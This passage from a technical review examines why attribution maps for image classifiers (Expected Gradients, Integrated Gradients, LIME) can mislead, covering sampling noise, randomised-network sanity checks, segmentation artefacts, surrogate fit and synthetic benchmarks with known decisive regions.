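With five samples, an outline from a high-contrast reference could plausibly remain visible. With 200, it should be far too faint to notice, unless the network responds unusually strongly to the blend of that reference and the input image. Gradients also change sign from pixel to pixel, which breaks outlines into speckle.

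This argument rests mostly on arithmetic, because none of these studies tested specifically for outlines of reference photographs. But Sturmfels and colleagues warn that a single randomly drawn reference can leave artefacts on the map. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, likewise describe averaging as a way to make any one reference less likely to dominate.

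Taking more samples doesn't help if they come from the same few images. A user who gives the SHAP library ten background images and takes 200 samples will use each image about 20 times, and each will still account for a tenth of the map. Two runs would agree closely because both contain traces of the same ten images. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave steadier SHAP values, and recommends using as many images or records as possible, even the whole training set. The study ranked variables rather than pixels, and found that the approximate ranking was stable even with small sets, although the exact order never fully repeated.

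No single number of samples makes every map stable. Erion and colleagues found that attributions settled at 100 to 200 references, but on synthetic data. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient with an AlexNet. Expected Gradients generally needs more. On this evidence, a few hundred samples is a sensible starting point for photographs, and Captum's five are far too few.

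Users can check whether they have used enough samples by computing the map twice with different random draws. If the draws are independent and $r$ is the correlation between the two maps, the ratio $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to the number of samples. For example, if two runs with 50 samples each correlate at 0.5, the ratio is 1. A correlation of 0.95 requires a ratio of 19, or about 19 × 50 = 950 samples per run. This is a better test than adding up the attributions, since errors in individual pixels can cancel in the sum.

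### When the photograph's own edges show through

Even a perfectly stable map can show things the network never learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random values, block by block from the output, and computing new maps after each step. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a junco, a small bird, was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks.

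When the signs of the attributions were ignored, the ranking of the pixels stayed similar to the original, but when the signs were kept, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise wrong answers. Integrated Gradients maps of a handwritten zero still showed the digit, although many attributions had changed sign.

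The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ explains most of this. Imagine an untrained linear network whose weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The typical size of a pixel's attribution, ignoring its sign, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert w_i(x_i-x'_i)\rvert\approx 0.8\,\tau\,\lvert x_i-x'_i\rvert$$

The gradient alone would be pure noise. Multiplying it by the difference between the photograph and the reference produces a noisy copy of that difference. With a black reference, the difference is the photograph itself.

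Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the factor's contribution by leaving it out. After they randomised three layers of an Inception network, maps without the factor looked random, while maps with it still showed the picture. They also compared local patterns in these maps with those in the original map using structural similarity, which was almost twice as high with the factor as without it.

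Some edges remain, however, even when the factor is left out. Adebayo and colleagues show that the gradient of a single untrained convolutional layer can act as an edge detector. In a uniform area, the filter is active at the same positions around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the gradient.

### What the randomised networks imply for Expected Gradients

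Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Expected Gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that their finding also applies to GradientSHAP because it contains the same factor, but the GradientSHAP maps they show leave the factor out. Those maps did change when they randomised the network.

In an untrained linear network, an Expected Gradients map shows how the photograph differs from the average reference image. If that average is mid-grey, a black bird and the white sky behind it both differ from it by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the map ignores whether the difference is positive or negative, the bird and sky are equally bright and the outline between them can vanish. The bird would stand out clearly against a grey sky.

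The tests are also weaker evidence about the methods than the surviving bird suggests. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the creators of Integrated Gradients, point out in their reply, *A Note about* (2018), that pixels equal to the black reference get an attribution of zero from any network, which inflates the similarity between the trained and randomised networks' maps. Among the remaining pixels, the rank correlation between the two normalised maps levelled off at about 0.42. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the signs are kept, and that results for the same method vary with the network and the task.

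A trained network's Expected Gradients map can look like an untrained network's without being wrong. In an example designed to produce this result, Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over pictures of digits and made the brightness of the noise encode the answer. A network with over 99% accuracy and an untrained one then had similar maps.

The results from randomised networks show that a recognisable object on an Expected Gradients map isn't evidence that the network recognised it. They don't show that a trained network's map is wrong, or how much of it comes from the photograph. The usual display makes this harder to judge. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, plot absolute values, which removes the signs, and trained and randomised networks differed most in their signs. Showing positive and negative attributions in different colours keeps the signs visible. Kokhlikyan and colleagues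 recommend comparing maps with and without the factor.

### Is a map wrong if another reference changes it?

Not necessarily. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit reference can be an advantage, because it states which question the map answers. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a class score of 8. The map has to add up to a different number for each set of references:

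| References | Their average score | The map explains |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | a gap of 8: why this picture scores more than an empty one |
| Random training images | 1 | a gap of 7: why it scores more than an ordinary picture |
| Other photographs of dogs | 7.5 | a gap of 0.5: why it scores more than a typical dog |

The last map may well not highlight the dog's head, because the other dogs have heads too. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about economic forecasts. Gradient SHAP with a broad set of references explains how a forecast differs from an average forecast, rather than how the two forecasts that an analyst wanted to compare differ from each other.

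It can therefore make sense to pick the reference to suit the question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) does this for medical images by using counterfactuals, generated versions of the same image that the classifier would label differently. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the neutral starting point by the network's predicted probabilities, which avoids having to decide what an empty image looks like.

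This defence works best when someone can put the question into words. "Why does this scan score higher than scans of healthy patients?" is clear, but it is hard to say what question someone is asking when they compare the scan with a square of random noise. The defence also doesn't justify ghosts or sampling noise, because two runs with the same references address the same question and should give the same result.

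The gradients used to compute the attributions may not be meaningful. Expected Gradients takes them on blends of the reference image and the input. Even if both are ordinary photographs, an equal blend of a dog and a lorry looks like a double exposure, unlike anything in the network's training set. Sarpong and Commey point out that training does nothing to constrain the gradients on such images. Some of the credit on an Expected Gradients map may therefore reflect how the network handles blended images, which is probably not what the user wanted explained.

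## How LIME's segments cut across objects

LIME doesn't compute gradients, so strides and max-pooling leave no lattice on its maps. Its most visible artefact is the jigsaw-like outlines of its segments, which it draws before the classifier processes any altered copies of the image. The segmentation depends only on the pixels' colours and positions, so two classifiers that rely on different parts of a picture still get maps made of the same pieces. Even an untrained network would get a map with a crisp edge along a dog's back.

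### How quickshift draws the outlines

Quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm, builds segments around places where many pixels of similar colour lie close together. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the version in the Python library scikit-image. It first computes a density for each pixel $i$:

$$P_i=\sum_{u}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_{iu}^2+c_{iu}^2}{2k^2}\Big)$$

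Here $d_{iu}$ is the distance between pixels $i$ and $u$ in the picture, $c_{iu}$ is their difference in colour, and $k$ is a setting called the kernel size. The sum covers a square window that reaches $3k$ pixels in each direction. A pixel in the middle of a blue patch has a high density because most of its neighbours are blue too.

Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest pixel in the window with a higher density, measuring distance in both position and colour. The links lead to density peaks, and all pixels that lead to the same peak form one segment. Another setting, the maximum distance, cuts links that are too long.

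In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, Rahnama and Tseng (2021) give LIME's settings as a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a value of 0.2 for weighting colour against position. With these settings, the window reaches 12 pixels each way. No link comes near the maximum distance, so the window largely determines segment size. Garreau proves that, in a simplified version of the algorithm, a flat area contains about one peak per window, or one segment per 25 × 25 pixels here. At that rate, a 224 × 224 picture would have about 80 segments.

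In a flat area, tiny variations such as camera noise determine where the peaks lie. In an example from Garreau, quickshift with scikit-image's default settings cut a nearly uniform part of a photograph into 56 segments. If a LIME map highlights one patch of clear sky, the shape of that patch is meaningless.

Quickshift does much better at sharp colour edges. A pixel next to an edge has fewer similar neighbours, so density falls towards the edge and the links on both sides point away from it. Segments therefore rarely cross the edge. Garreau's proof guarantees a clean cut only where the colours differ by at least $3k$. With LIME's settings, that would be about 60 units on a scale where black and white are 100 apart. The proof assumes a slightly larger kernel than LIME's, and quickshift can also follow weaker edges.

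### Segments that join an object to its background

Many objects lack that contrast. In a photograph of a castle, Rahnama and Tseng found that quickshift had joined a wall to the similarly coloured sky. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows the same error on photographs of skin lesions. Where a lesion varied in colour, some segments contained both lesion and healthy skin. A map that highlights such a segment suggests that the classifier relied on pixels outside the lesion, whether or not it did. Making more altered copies doesn't help, because LIME always hides the lesion and the healthy skin in that segment together.

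Counting the segments does not reveal this error. For another castle photograph, Rahnama and Tseng compared colour weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which produced 73 and 81 segments. Despite the similar totals, the higher weight merged more of the castle's details with the background. They were promoting a rival method and used only a few examples, so their work shows that the error occurs but not how often.

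### Evidence spread over several segments

Quickshift can also split the pixels a classifier relies on across several segments. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the consequences for a simple shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. When LIME hides segments by filling them with black, hiding any segment that contains part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

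Suppose the shape lies across $p$ segments. Among the copies that show one of them, the other $p-1$ are all visible in a share of $1/2^{p-1}$, and only then does the detector return 1. Among the copies that hide it, the detector always returns 0. Without distance weights, the segment's coefficient is the difference between these two averages:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

Segments that contain no part of the shape get a coefficient of 0. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this prediction by running LIME five times on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 copies each time, and the coefficients were close to the predicted values.

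So LIME finds the right segments, but the formula doesn't depend on how much of the shape each one contains. If 99 pixels of the shape lie in one segment and a single pixel in its neighbour, both segments get 0.5 and light up equally.

The coefficients also shrink quickly as $p$ grows. Under the same assumptions, the surrogate model reproduces a share $p/(2^p-1)$ of the variation in the detector's output:

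| Segments containing part of the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum of the coefficients | Variation the surrogate reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 16% |

A linear surrogate can't represent that the detector needs all the parts at once, or that any one of them is enough. For example, a detector might return 1 if either a dog's head or its tail is visible, with each in its own segment. Its output is always 1 when the head is visible, and is 1 in half of the copies when the head is hidden. The head and tail therefore each get a coefficient of 0.5, the same as for a detector that needs both.

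Splitting also favours compact objects over large backgrounds. Suppose a classifier's output is a sum to which the animal contributes 0.3 and the snow around it 0.5. If the animal covers 3 segments and the snow 25, each animal segment gets a coefficient of 0.1 and each snow segment 0.02. LIME's default display of the five highest coefficients then shows the whole animal and at most two patches of snow, although the snow contributed more.

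### Small pictures have too few segments

Quickshift's window has a fixed size in pixels, so the number of segments depends on the size of the picture. When Garreau halved the width and height of photographs from three collections, the number of segments fell by a factor of 3.3 to 4.3 on average, close to the predicted 4.

At one segment per 25 × 25 pixels, a 64 × 64 picture has about seven segments and a 32 × 32 picture has one or two. These figures are rough because the theory doesn't cover the area near the picture's edge. Still, showing the top five segments would cover most of the larger picture and could cover all of the smaller one.

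Rahnama and Tseng report that LIME failed to produce good explanations for CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, and show segments that merge the object with its surroundings. A smaller kernel helps. Garreau and Mardaoui used a kernel size of 1 for CIFAR-10, which gives about 20 segments by the same rule. Large pictures have the opposite problem of too many segments. A page scanned at 1,000 × 750 pixels would have about 1,200, more than the number of altered copies LIME makes by default.

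### Four algorithms and a hand-marked parasite

LIME can also use segmentation algorithms other than Quickshift. SLIC starts from a regular grid of points and assigns each pixel to the point nearest in colour and position, so the user can choose the number of segments and how compact they are. Compact-Watershed grows segments from seed points until they meet, and also keeps them compact. Felzenszwalb's algorithm merges neighbouring pixels as long as the differences between them stay small, which produces segments of very uneven size.

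Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared these algorithms on microscope pictures of blood cells. They trained a ResNet50 to detect malaria, with 96% accuracy on test pictures, and selected 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite. For each of the 85 cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top segment with a region that people had marked as relevant. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

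| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except the default version of quickshift to maximise the overlap, so most of that version's deficit reflects its settings. The fairer comparison is with tuned quickshift, which trails Compact-Watershed by 0.09. An overlap of 0.98 between a segment and a hand-marked region is also surprisingly high. The score may have included background pixels outside both, which would raise the score of every algorithm that produces small segments.

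The comparison shows that segments can fit a parasite well, but not that the network relied on the parasite, because the segments were judged against human judgement. Schallner and colleagues also warn that small, even segments may do worse on large, irregular features. They dropped a second test, on stressed tobacco plants, because the classifier was right only half the time.

### Letting the user draw the outline

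With LIMEcraft, the user outlines an object by hand or uploads a mask. The software then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no segment crosses the outline, and the user chooses how many segments each part gets. This fixed the segmentation of one sharply bordered lesion, which LIME had divided into only two segments while dividing the surrounding skin much more finely.

A fixed outline also makes the map steadier. Hryniewska and colleagues added increasingly strong noise to ten pictures of handwritten digits, and under strong noise LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's. This is partly a result of the test's design, because noise can move automatic outlines but not one that a person drew beforehand.

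In a survey of 20 people, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question. Respondents who knew LIME well rated its automatic segments lowest. But LIMEcraft's outlines come from the user's expectations instead of the photograph. Hryniewska and colleagues point out that someone who overlooks a lesion won't outline it. The map will also have a neat border around whatever the user outlines, even if the classifier didn't use that border.

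### Invoices, forms and hidden shortcuts

Scanned documents are a hard case for colour-based segments, because most of a page is white and the evidence is often a few characters. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on scans in 16 categories, then explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused with one another.

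They compared quickshift and SLIC with segments made from the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, with plain grids, and with combinations of boxes and grids. Agreement between runs is the average rank correlation of the segments' coefficients when LIME repeats the explanation with new, randomly altered copies of the image. The fit, R², is the share of variation in the classifier's output that the surrogate reproduces.

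| Segmentation | Agreement between runs | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the gains to segments that match a document's structure, but in their results the number of segments seems to matter at least as much for stability. The plain grid, which ignores the page's content, was the most stable, while text boxes combined with a fine grid did worse than SLIC. However, text boxes can isolate a small piece of evidence, which a coarse grid can't do.

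Telnoff and colleagues tested this on a known flaw in the collection. Many documents carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier research had found that networks rely on them. The text-box version ranked the code as the most important segment in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC segments, the code ranked among the top five in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its lowest was 71. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the blank paper around it.

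The 15 documents were ones where text boxes had already found the code, so the comparison couldn't reveal cases where only SLIC did. Still, an auditor who used SLIC would have missed the shortcut in most of them. In the husky example, LIME did reveal a classifier's reliance on snow, which fills whole segments, unlike a printed code.

Segmentation also matters beyond LIME. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the components of RISE, a related method that also hides random parts of a picture. The choice of segmentation significantly affected their quality score. The formula that turns the outputs into attributions, which other papers often focus on, made little difference.

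### What goes into the holes

LIME's coefficients also depend on what replaces a hidden segment. As the eight-pixel example showed, a segment can lose nearly all its credit if the fill resembles it. Garreau and Mardaoui's result for shape detectors includes an extreme case. With the default mean-colour fill, a bright shape inside uniformly bright segments stays above the detector's threshold even when LIME hides it, so the output never changes and the map is blank.

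Filling hidden segments with black removes more of the evidence than filling them with their mean colours, but on a white page with half its segments hidden, the network receives a patchwork of large black shapes that no scanner would produce. Mean colours look less jarring, but if the segments are small, a picture with all of them hidden is still a coarse mosaic of the original, and the network may still recognise the object. Both fills can create new edges along the segments' outlines.

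The network normally hasn't seen such pictures in training, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it classifies ordinary ones. Hryniewska and colleagues cite an experiment by Amir Hossein Akhavan Rahnama and Henrik Boström, who found that LIME's altered examples differ distinctly from training data. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this difference. A dishonest developer can build a classifier that discriminates on real inputs but not on inputs that look like LIME's copies, so that LIME's explanation looks harmless.

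One way to reduce the problem is to hide fewer segments. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* kept each segment visible with a probability of 70%, instead of LIME's usual 50%, and filled the hidden segments with the whole picture's mean colour.

### Why two runs give different maps

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its coefficients contain sampling error. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that they settle down eventually. For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, all coefficients together come within a distance $\epsilon$ of their limit, with probability at least $1-\eta$, if the number of copies $n$ satisfies

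$$n\gtrsim \epsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of segments and $\nu$ the width of the distance weights. The theorem leaves out regularisation. It establishes that a limit exists, but is useless for choosing $n$. With 100 segments, the default width of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and 95% certainty, it asks for more than $10^{44}$ copies, even before counting the constant that the formula omits. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor for many segments or narrow weights.

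A rough estimate from ordinary regression is more practical. If we ignore the distance weights and assume the true coefficients are scattered around zero, the correlation $r$ between two runs follows

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\approx\frac{n-d}{d}\cdot\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

With 1,000 copies and an R² of 0.4, two runs would correlate at about 0.98 for 16 segments, 0.86 for 100 and 0.50 for 400. Telnoff and colleagues likewise observed that agreement rose with the number of copies and fell with the number of segments. Steep distance weights reduce agreement further because only a few copies then have much influence on the fit, which probably explains the poor overlap between Tan and colleagues' runs.

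Larger segments easily make LIME's maps more stable, but they are also more likely to mix evidence with background. Even if two maps from a 4 × 4 grid are identical, they can't show which part of a large cell mattered.

### Segments as sums of pixel attributions

For linear scores, as in the eight-pixel example, a segment's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions, measured against the fill. Garreau and Mardaoui extended this to other smooth networks. There the coefficient is roughly the sum of the segment's Integrated Gradients, with the completely filled picture $\bar{x}$ as the reference image:

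$$\beta_j\approx\sum_{i\in\text{segment }j}\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\bar{x})$$

They tested the approximation on 1,000 photographs per network by comparing the five highest-ranked segments from each method. On CIFAR-10, the Jaccard overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a 12-layer network. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception v3. An overlap of 0.43 means the two lists share about three of their five segments. Choosing segments at random would give an overlap of about 0.05.

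The coefficients differed much more than the lists did, perhaps because Integrated Gradients fades all the segments in together, whereas LIME switches each one on and off independently. For example, in a smooth version of the shape detector, whose output is the product of the segments' visibilities, Integrated Gradients gives each of four segments 0.25 and LIME gives each 0.125. The four segments still rank above all the others in both maps.

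This link lets us isolate the disagreement between LIME and gradient maps that comes from segment outlines. If we sum Integrated Gradients within LIME's segments, using the filled picture as the reference, both maps have the same outlines. Any remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as interactions between segments or sampling error. The comparison needs a network with usable gradients. It doesn't work for a classifier made of decision trees, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, though LIME still works.

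A segment map gives a correct but coarse account of where the score came from if the effects of the segments roughly add up and the evidence fills most of a segment. For example, a map that marks a bird and leaves out the sky can be accurate. If the evidence is a thin fracture or a printed code, the highlight will be far larger than the evidence. Contributions within a segment can also cancel. If one half of a segment raises the score by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the coefficient is zero and the segment looks irrelevant.

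An easy way to check a map is to run LIME again with a different segmentation. A highlight that stays on the same part of the object is more credible than one that moves with the segment outlines.

### Measuring the surrogate's fit for each picture

If the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs badly, its coefficients describe little of what the classifier does. For an output $f(x_n)$ and a surrogate prediction $g(z_n)$, the weighted fit is

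$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_n\pi_n\,\big(f(x_n)-g(z_n)\big)^2}{\sum_n\pi_n\,\big(f(x_n)-\bar f\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the weighted average output. LIME already has all these numbers after fitting the surrogate, so the check needs no further queries to the classifier.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* reports this fit for networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. The study used SLIC with up to 150 segments and 1,200 altered copies per picture. It trained ten versions of each network's final layers.

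| Network | Mean R² | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.60 | 0.29–0.82 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.30–0.79 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.54 | 0.24–0.82 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.48 | 0.27–0.77 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.44 | 0.23–0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.44 | 0.21–0.79 |

The surrogate's fit varies much more within each network than between networks. For VGG16, the surrogate reproduced 82% of the variation in the best case and 29% in the worst, and the two maps could look equally definite. A network's average fit is therefore a poor guide to the fit of any particular map.

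Even these figures may be slightly too high. An unregularised surrogate with $d$ coefficients reaches an R² of about $d/n$ on $n$ copies of pure noise if we measure R² on the same copies we used to fit the surrogate. For 150 segments and 1,200 copies, that is about 0.13. If quickshift produced many more segments than SLIC, this could also explain why it had a better fit on documents despite being much less stable. Measuring the fit on fresh copies avoids the problem.

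A good fit also doesn't mean that the network learned the right thing, since LIME can accurately describe a network that didn't. The two VGG networks had the highest average fit, but they predicted authenticity almost entirely by tracking image quality.

The study's final test combined 60 networks into one predictor. LIME's surrogates reached an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but their maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6 with maps made by masking small squares and recording the change in the output. The study concluded that LIME wasn't a viable substitute for the much slower masking method. The masking maps depend on the chosen square sizes, so the disagreement doesn't prove that LIME's maps were wrong. But R² only measures how well the surrogate predicts the effect of hiding whole segments, not where the evidence lies inside them. In the eight-pixel example, the fit was perfect even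 though three of the four highlighted pixels had no effect on the score.

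## Test images where the decisive region is known

Researchers can check whether a map marks the right place by making images in which only one region predicts the label. Suppose that region is a corner of an X-ray containing a small timestamp. A network that gets the labels right must be using the timestamp, so the corner is the decisive region and a correct map has to mark it. Researchers can then measure how much of the attribution falls elsewhere.

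### Coin-toss labels and planted marks

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah, is the most useful study of this kind for this comparison because it tested Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP on the same networks. Ribeiro co-invented LIME.

The researchers collected 1,200 photographs from Flickr for each of several bird species that a ResNet-34 often confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. Each of their networks had to separate two similar species. They first destroyed the link between the bird and its label by tossing a coin for every photograph, so a network that looks only at the bird can expect to be right half the time. Then they altered every photograph with a positive label and left the others unchanged. They used five alterations, one per network:

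| Alteration | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Blurring | everywhere outside a central circle |
| Dimming | inside a central circle, strongest in the middle |
| Colour shift | in a vertical stripe |
| Noise | on random pixels in a vertical stripe |
| Watermark ("IMG" and four digits) | at a random spot inside a fixed rectangle |

Earlier experiments lacked the coin toss. In one, dogs and birds appeared on backgrounds that always matched the animal, and the experimenters concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Yilun Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those pictures and found that it did well on either the background or the animal alone. Cutting out the animal doesn't solve the problem, because the shape of the hole still reveals which animal was there.

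If each label survives with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, no network can expect an accuracy above $\max(r,1-r)$ without using the alteration. With a coin toss, this limit is 50%. A network could still beat it by luck on a finite test set of $N$ pictures, but the probability of reaching an accuracy of $p$ is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}\,0.5^N$$

For 95% accuracy on 200 test pictures, that is about $10^{-44}$.

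For pictures of either class, the known decisive region includes every place where the alteration could appear, because a network can also use the absence of a mark as evidence. Suppose positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative pictures have it at the bottom. A network can tell them apart by checking only the top edge, so a correct map of a negative picture can highlight the top edge even though it has no watermark there.

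The study's measure is the share of attribution inside this region $R$, ignoring signs:

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}\lvert s_i\rvert}{\sum_{i}\lvert s_i\rvert}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The researchers expected a correct map to score close to 100%. A random map would score about the percentage of the picture that the region covers.

### How much attribution landed on the marks

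The results cover only the networks that reached an accuracy above 95%, about 70 of 100. The last column below is derived from the two before it and shows how bright the average pixel inside the region was compared with the average pixel outside it. "All methods" also includes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

| Method | Alteration | Share of attribution in the region | Region's share of the picture | Brightness inside compared with outside |
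|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | all | 69% | 40% | 3.3 times |
| GradientSHAP | watermark | 82% | 31% | 10 times |
| GradientSHAP | blurring | 47% | 36% | 1.6 times |
| LIME | all | 49% | 40% | 1.4 times |
| All methods | watermark | 56% | 31% | 2.8 times |
| All methods | blurring | 45% | 36% | 1.5 times |

GradientSHAP did best overall and LIME worst, so Grad-CAM's average lies between 49% and 69%. No method came close to 100% on all five alterations.

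Yilun Zhou and colleagues suggest that watermarks are easier to find because they resemble objects, which convolutional layers tend to learn to detect. They attribute LIME's low score to segments that don't isolate the alteration. LIME's default fill may also contribute when the alteration is a blur. Replacing a blurred segment with its mean colour removes even more detail, so the segment looks more blurred when LIME is supposed to have removed the blur.

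The maps also marked the region slightly less when the alteration was missing (an average share of 56%) than when it was present (59%). LIME can hide a watermark but can't add one to an unmarked picture. GradientSHAP has an advantage here because the study used the whole test set as reference images. If about half of these carry the watermark, an unmarked picture differs inside the rectangle from the marked ones, so GradientSHAP can assign credit there.

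Three further experiments checked whether the share changed when it should. In the first, the share should have risen during training, because a network must depend more on the alteration as its accuracy rises. It rose consistently only for GradientSHAP on watermarks. In the second, the researchers varied the alterations' visibility, for example by setting the watermark's font size between 7 and 15 pixels. GradientSHAP generally assigned a larger share to more visible alterations, while the shares from Grad-CAM and LIME stayed roughly constant. A constant share is better if the network relies on the mark equally at every size, but a method that barely responds to the mark would also produce one.

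In the third experiment, they kept more of the original labels, so the network could also learn from the bird. There is no single correct share in this case, but Shapley values give a lower limit. For a perfect network, the altered region by itself raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Added to the bird, it raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 100%. The region's share of the credit is the average of these two gains divided by the total gain of 0.5:

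$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[0.5+(1-r)\big]}{0.5}=1.5-r$$

This is at least 100% when $r$ is 0.5, 70% when it is 0.8, and 50% when all the labels are correct. Among the three methods, only GradientSHAP's maps of watermarked pictures clearly followed this decline.

### An accurate network can still react to the bird

These results show that the maps are imprecise, but not all of the attribution outside the mark is error. High accuracy proves that the network's answers depend on the mark, but the rest of the picture may still affect the class score.

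Suppose a watermark adds 5 to the score and its absence subtracts 5, while the bird's plumage adds or subtracts 2 though it is irrelevant to the correct label. The watermark always determines the sign of the score, so the network is right every time. A faithful map would still put 2/7, or 29%, of its attribution on the bird.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, describe what may be a real case. They trained networks to tell whether synthetic pictures contained one or two crosses. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in the training pictures but the wrong one in the test pictures. An ordinary ResNet-18 learned to rely on the box and got the test pictures systematically wrong. The researchers trained another version with all the pixels outside the crosses shuffled, so it couldn't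 learn what the box meant. This version counted the crosses correctly on the test pictures, yet its average Integrated Gradients map still marked the box. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the box changed the network's score without changing its answers, or whether the method overstated the box's effect.

The study's measure also penalizes noise heavily because it sums absolute values. Positive and negative speckle therefore don't cancel, and faint speckle across a large background can add up to a sizeable share of the total. Grad-CAM's coarse cells and wide receptive fields can shift a highlight outside the region even when the network used only the mark.

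### Background that helps to cancel noise

Background can also be useful without containing any information about the label. The usual example is lighting. Suppose a small patch is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings in positive pictures and equally bright in negative ones, while the lighting varies between 0.2 and 0.8. A patch with a brightness of 0.7 could be a marked patch under a light of 0.5 or an unmarked one under a light of 0.7. The surroundings settle it, so a sensible network computes

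$$\text{score}=\text{patch}-\text{surroundings}$$

The surroundings alone can't be used to predict the class, because the average lighting is the same in both classes. They are a suppressor, like the noise-cancelling input in the earlier linear model.

In a positive picture under a light of 0.8, the patch is 1.0 and the surroundings are 0.8. If positive and negative references are equally common, they average 0.6 for the patch and 0.5 for the surroundings. Expected Gradients then gives the patch 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the surroundings −(0.8 − 0.5) = −0.3. If signs are ignored, 43% of the attribution falls on the surroundings, and all of it is correct. LIME with a black fill would give the patch 1.0 and the surroundings −0.8, but its default display would hide the negative segment, so the network would appear to use only the patch.

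In the bird study, a network may need pixels outside the altered region to recognise the alteration. Some photographs are dark all over, so to recognise a dimmed centre, the network may need to compare it with the edges. To recognise a blurred border, it may need the sharp centre. This weakens the claim by Yilun Zhou and colleagues that pixels outside the altered region "absolutely cannot contribute" to high accuracy. Those pixels can't produce it by themselves, because the labels are random, but they may still help as a comparison. White letters require much less comparison, which may be another reason why the watermark scores were higher.

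*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) is a benchmark built around this effect. Each 64 × 64 pixel image contains T- or L-shaped Tetris pieces on one of three backgrounds. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so the network cannot use the pixels around a shape to estimate the noise on top of it. In smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the surroundings can help the network subtract the noise. The third background is an ImageNet photograph. The main results include LIME and Gradient SHAP, but not Grad-CAM. For methods that needed a reference, the researchers generally used zeros, which would make Gradient SHAP a sampled version of Integrated Gradients.

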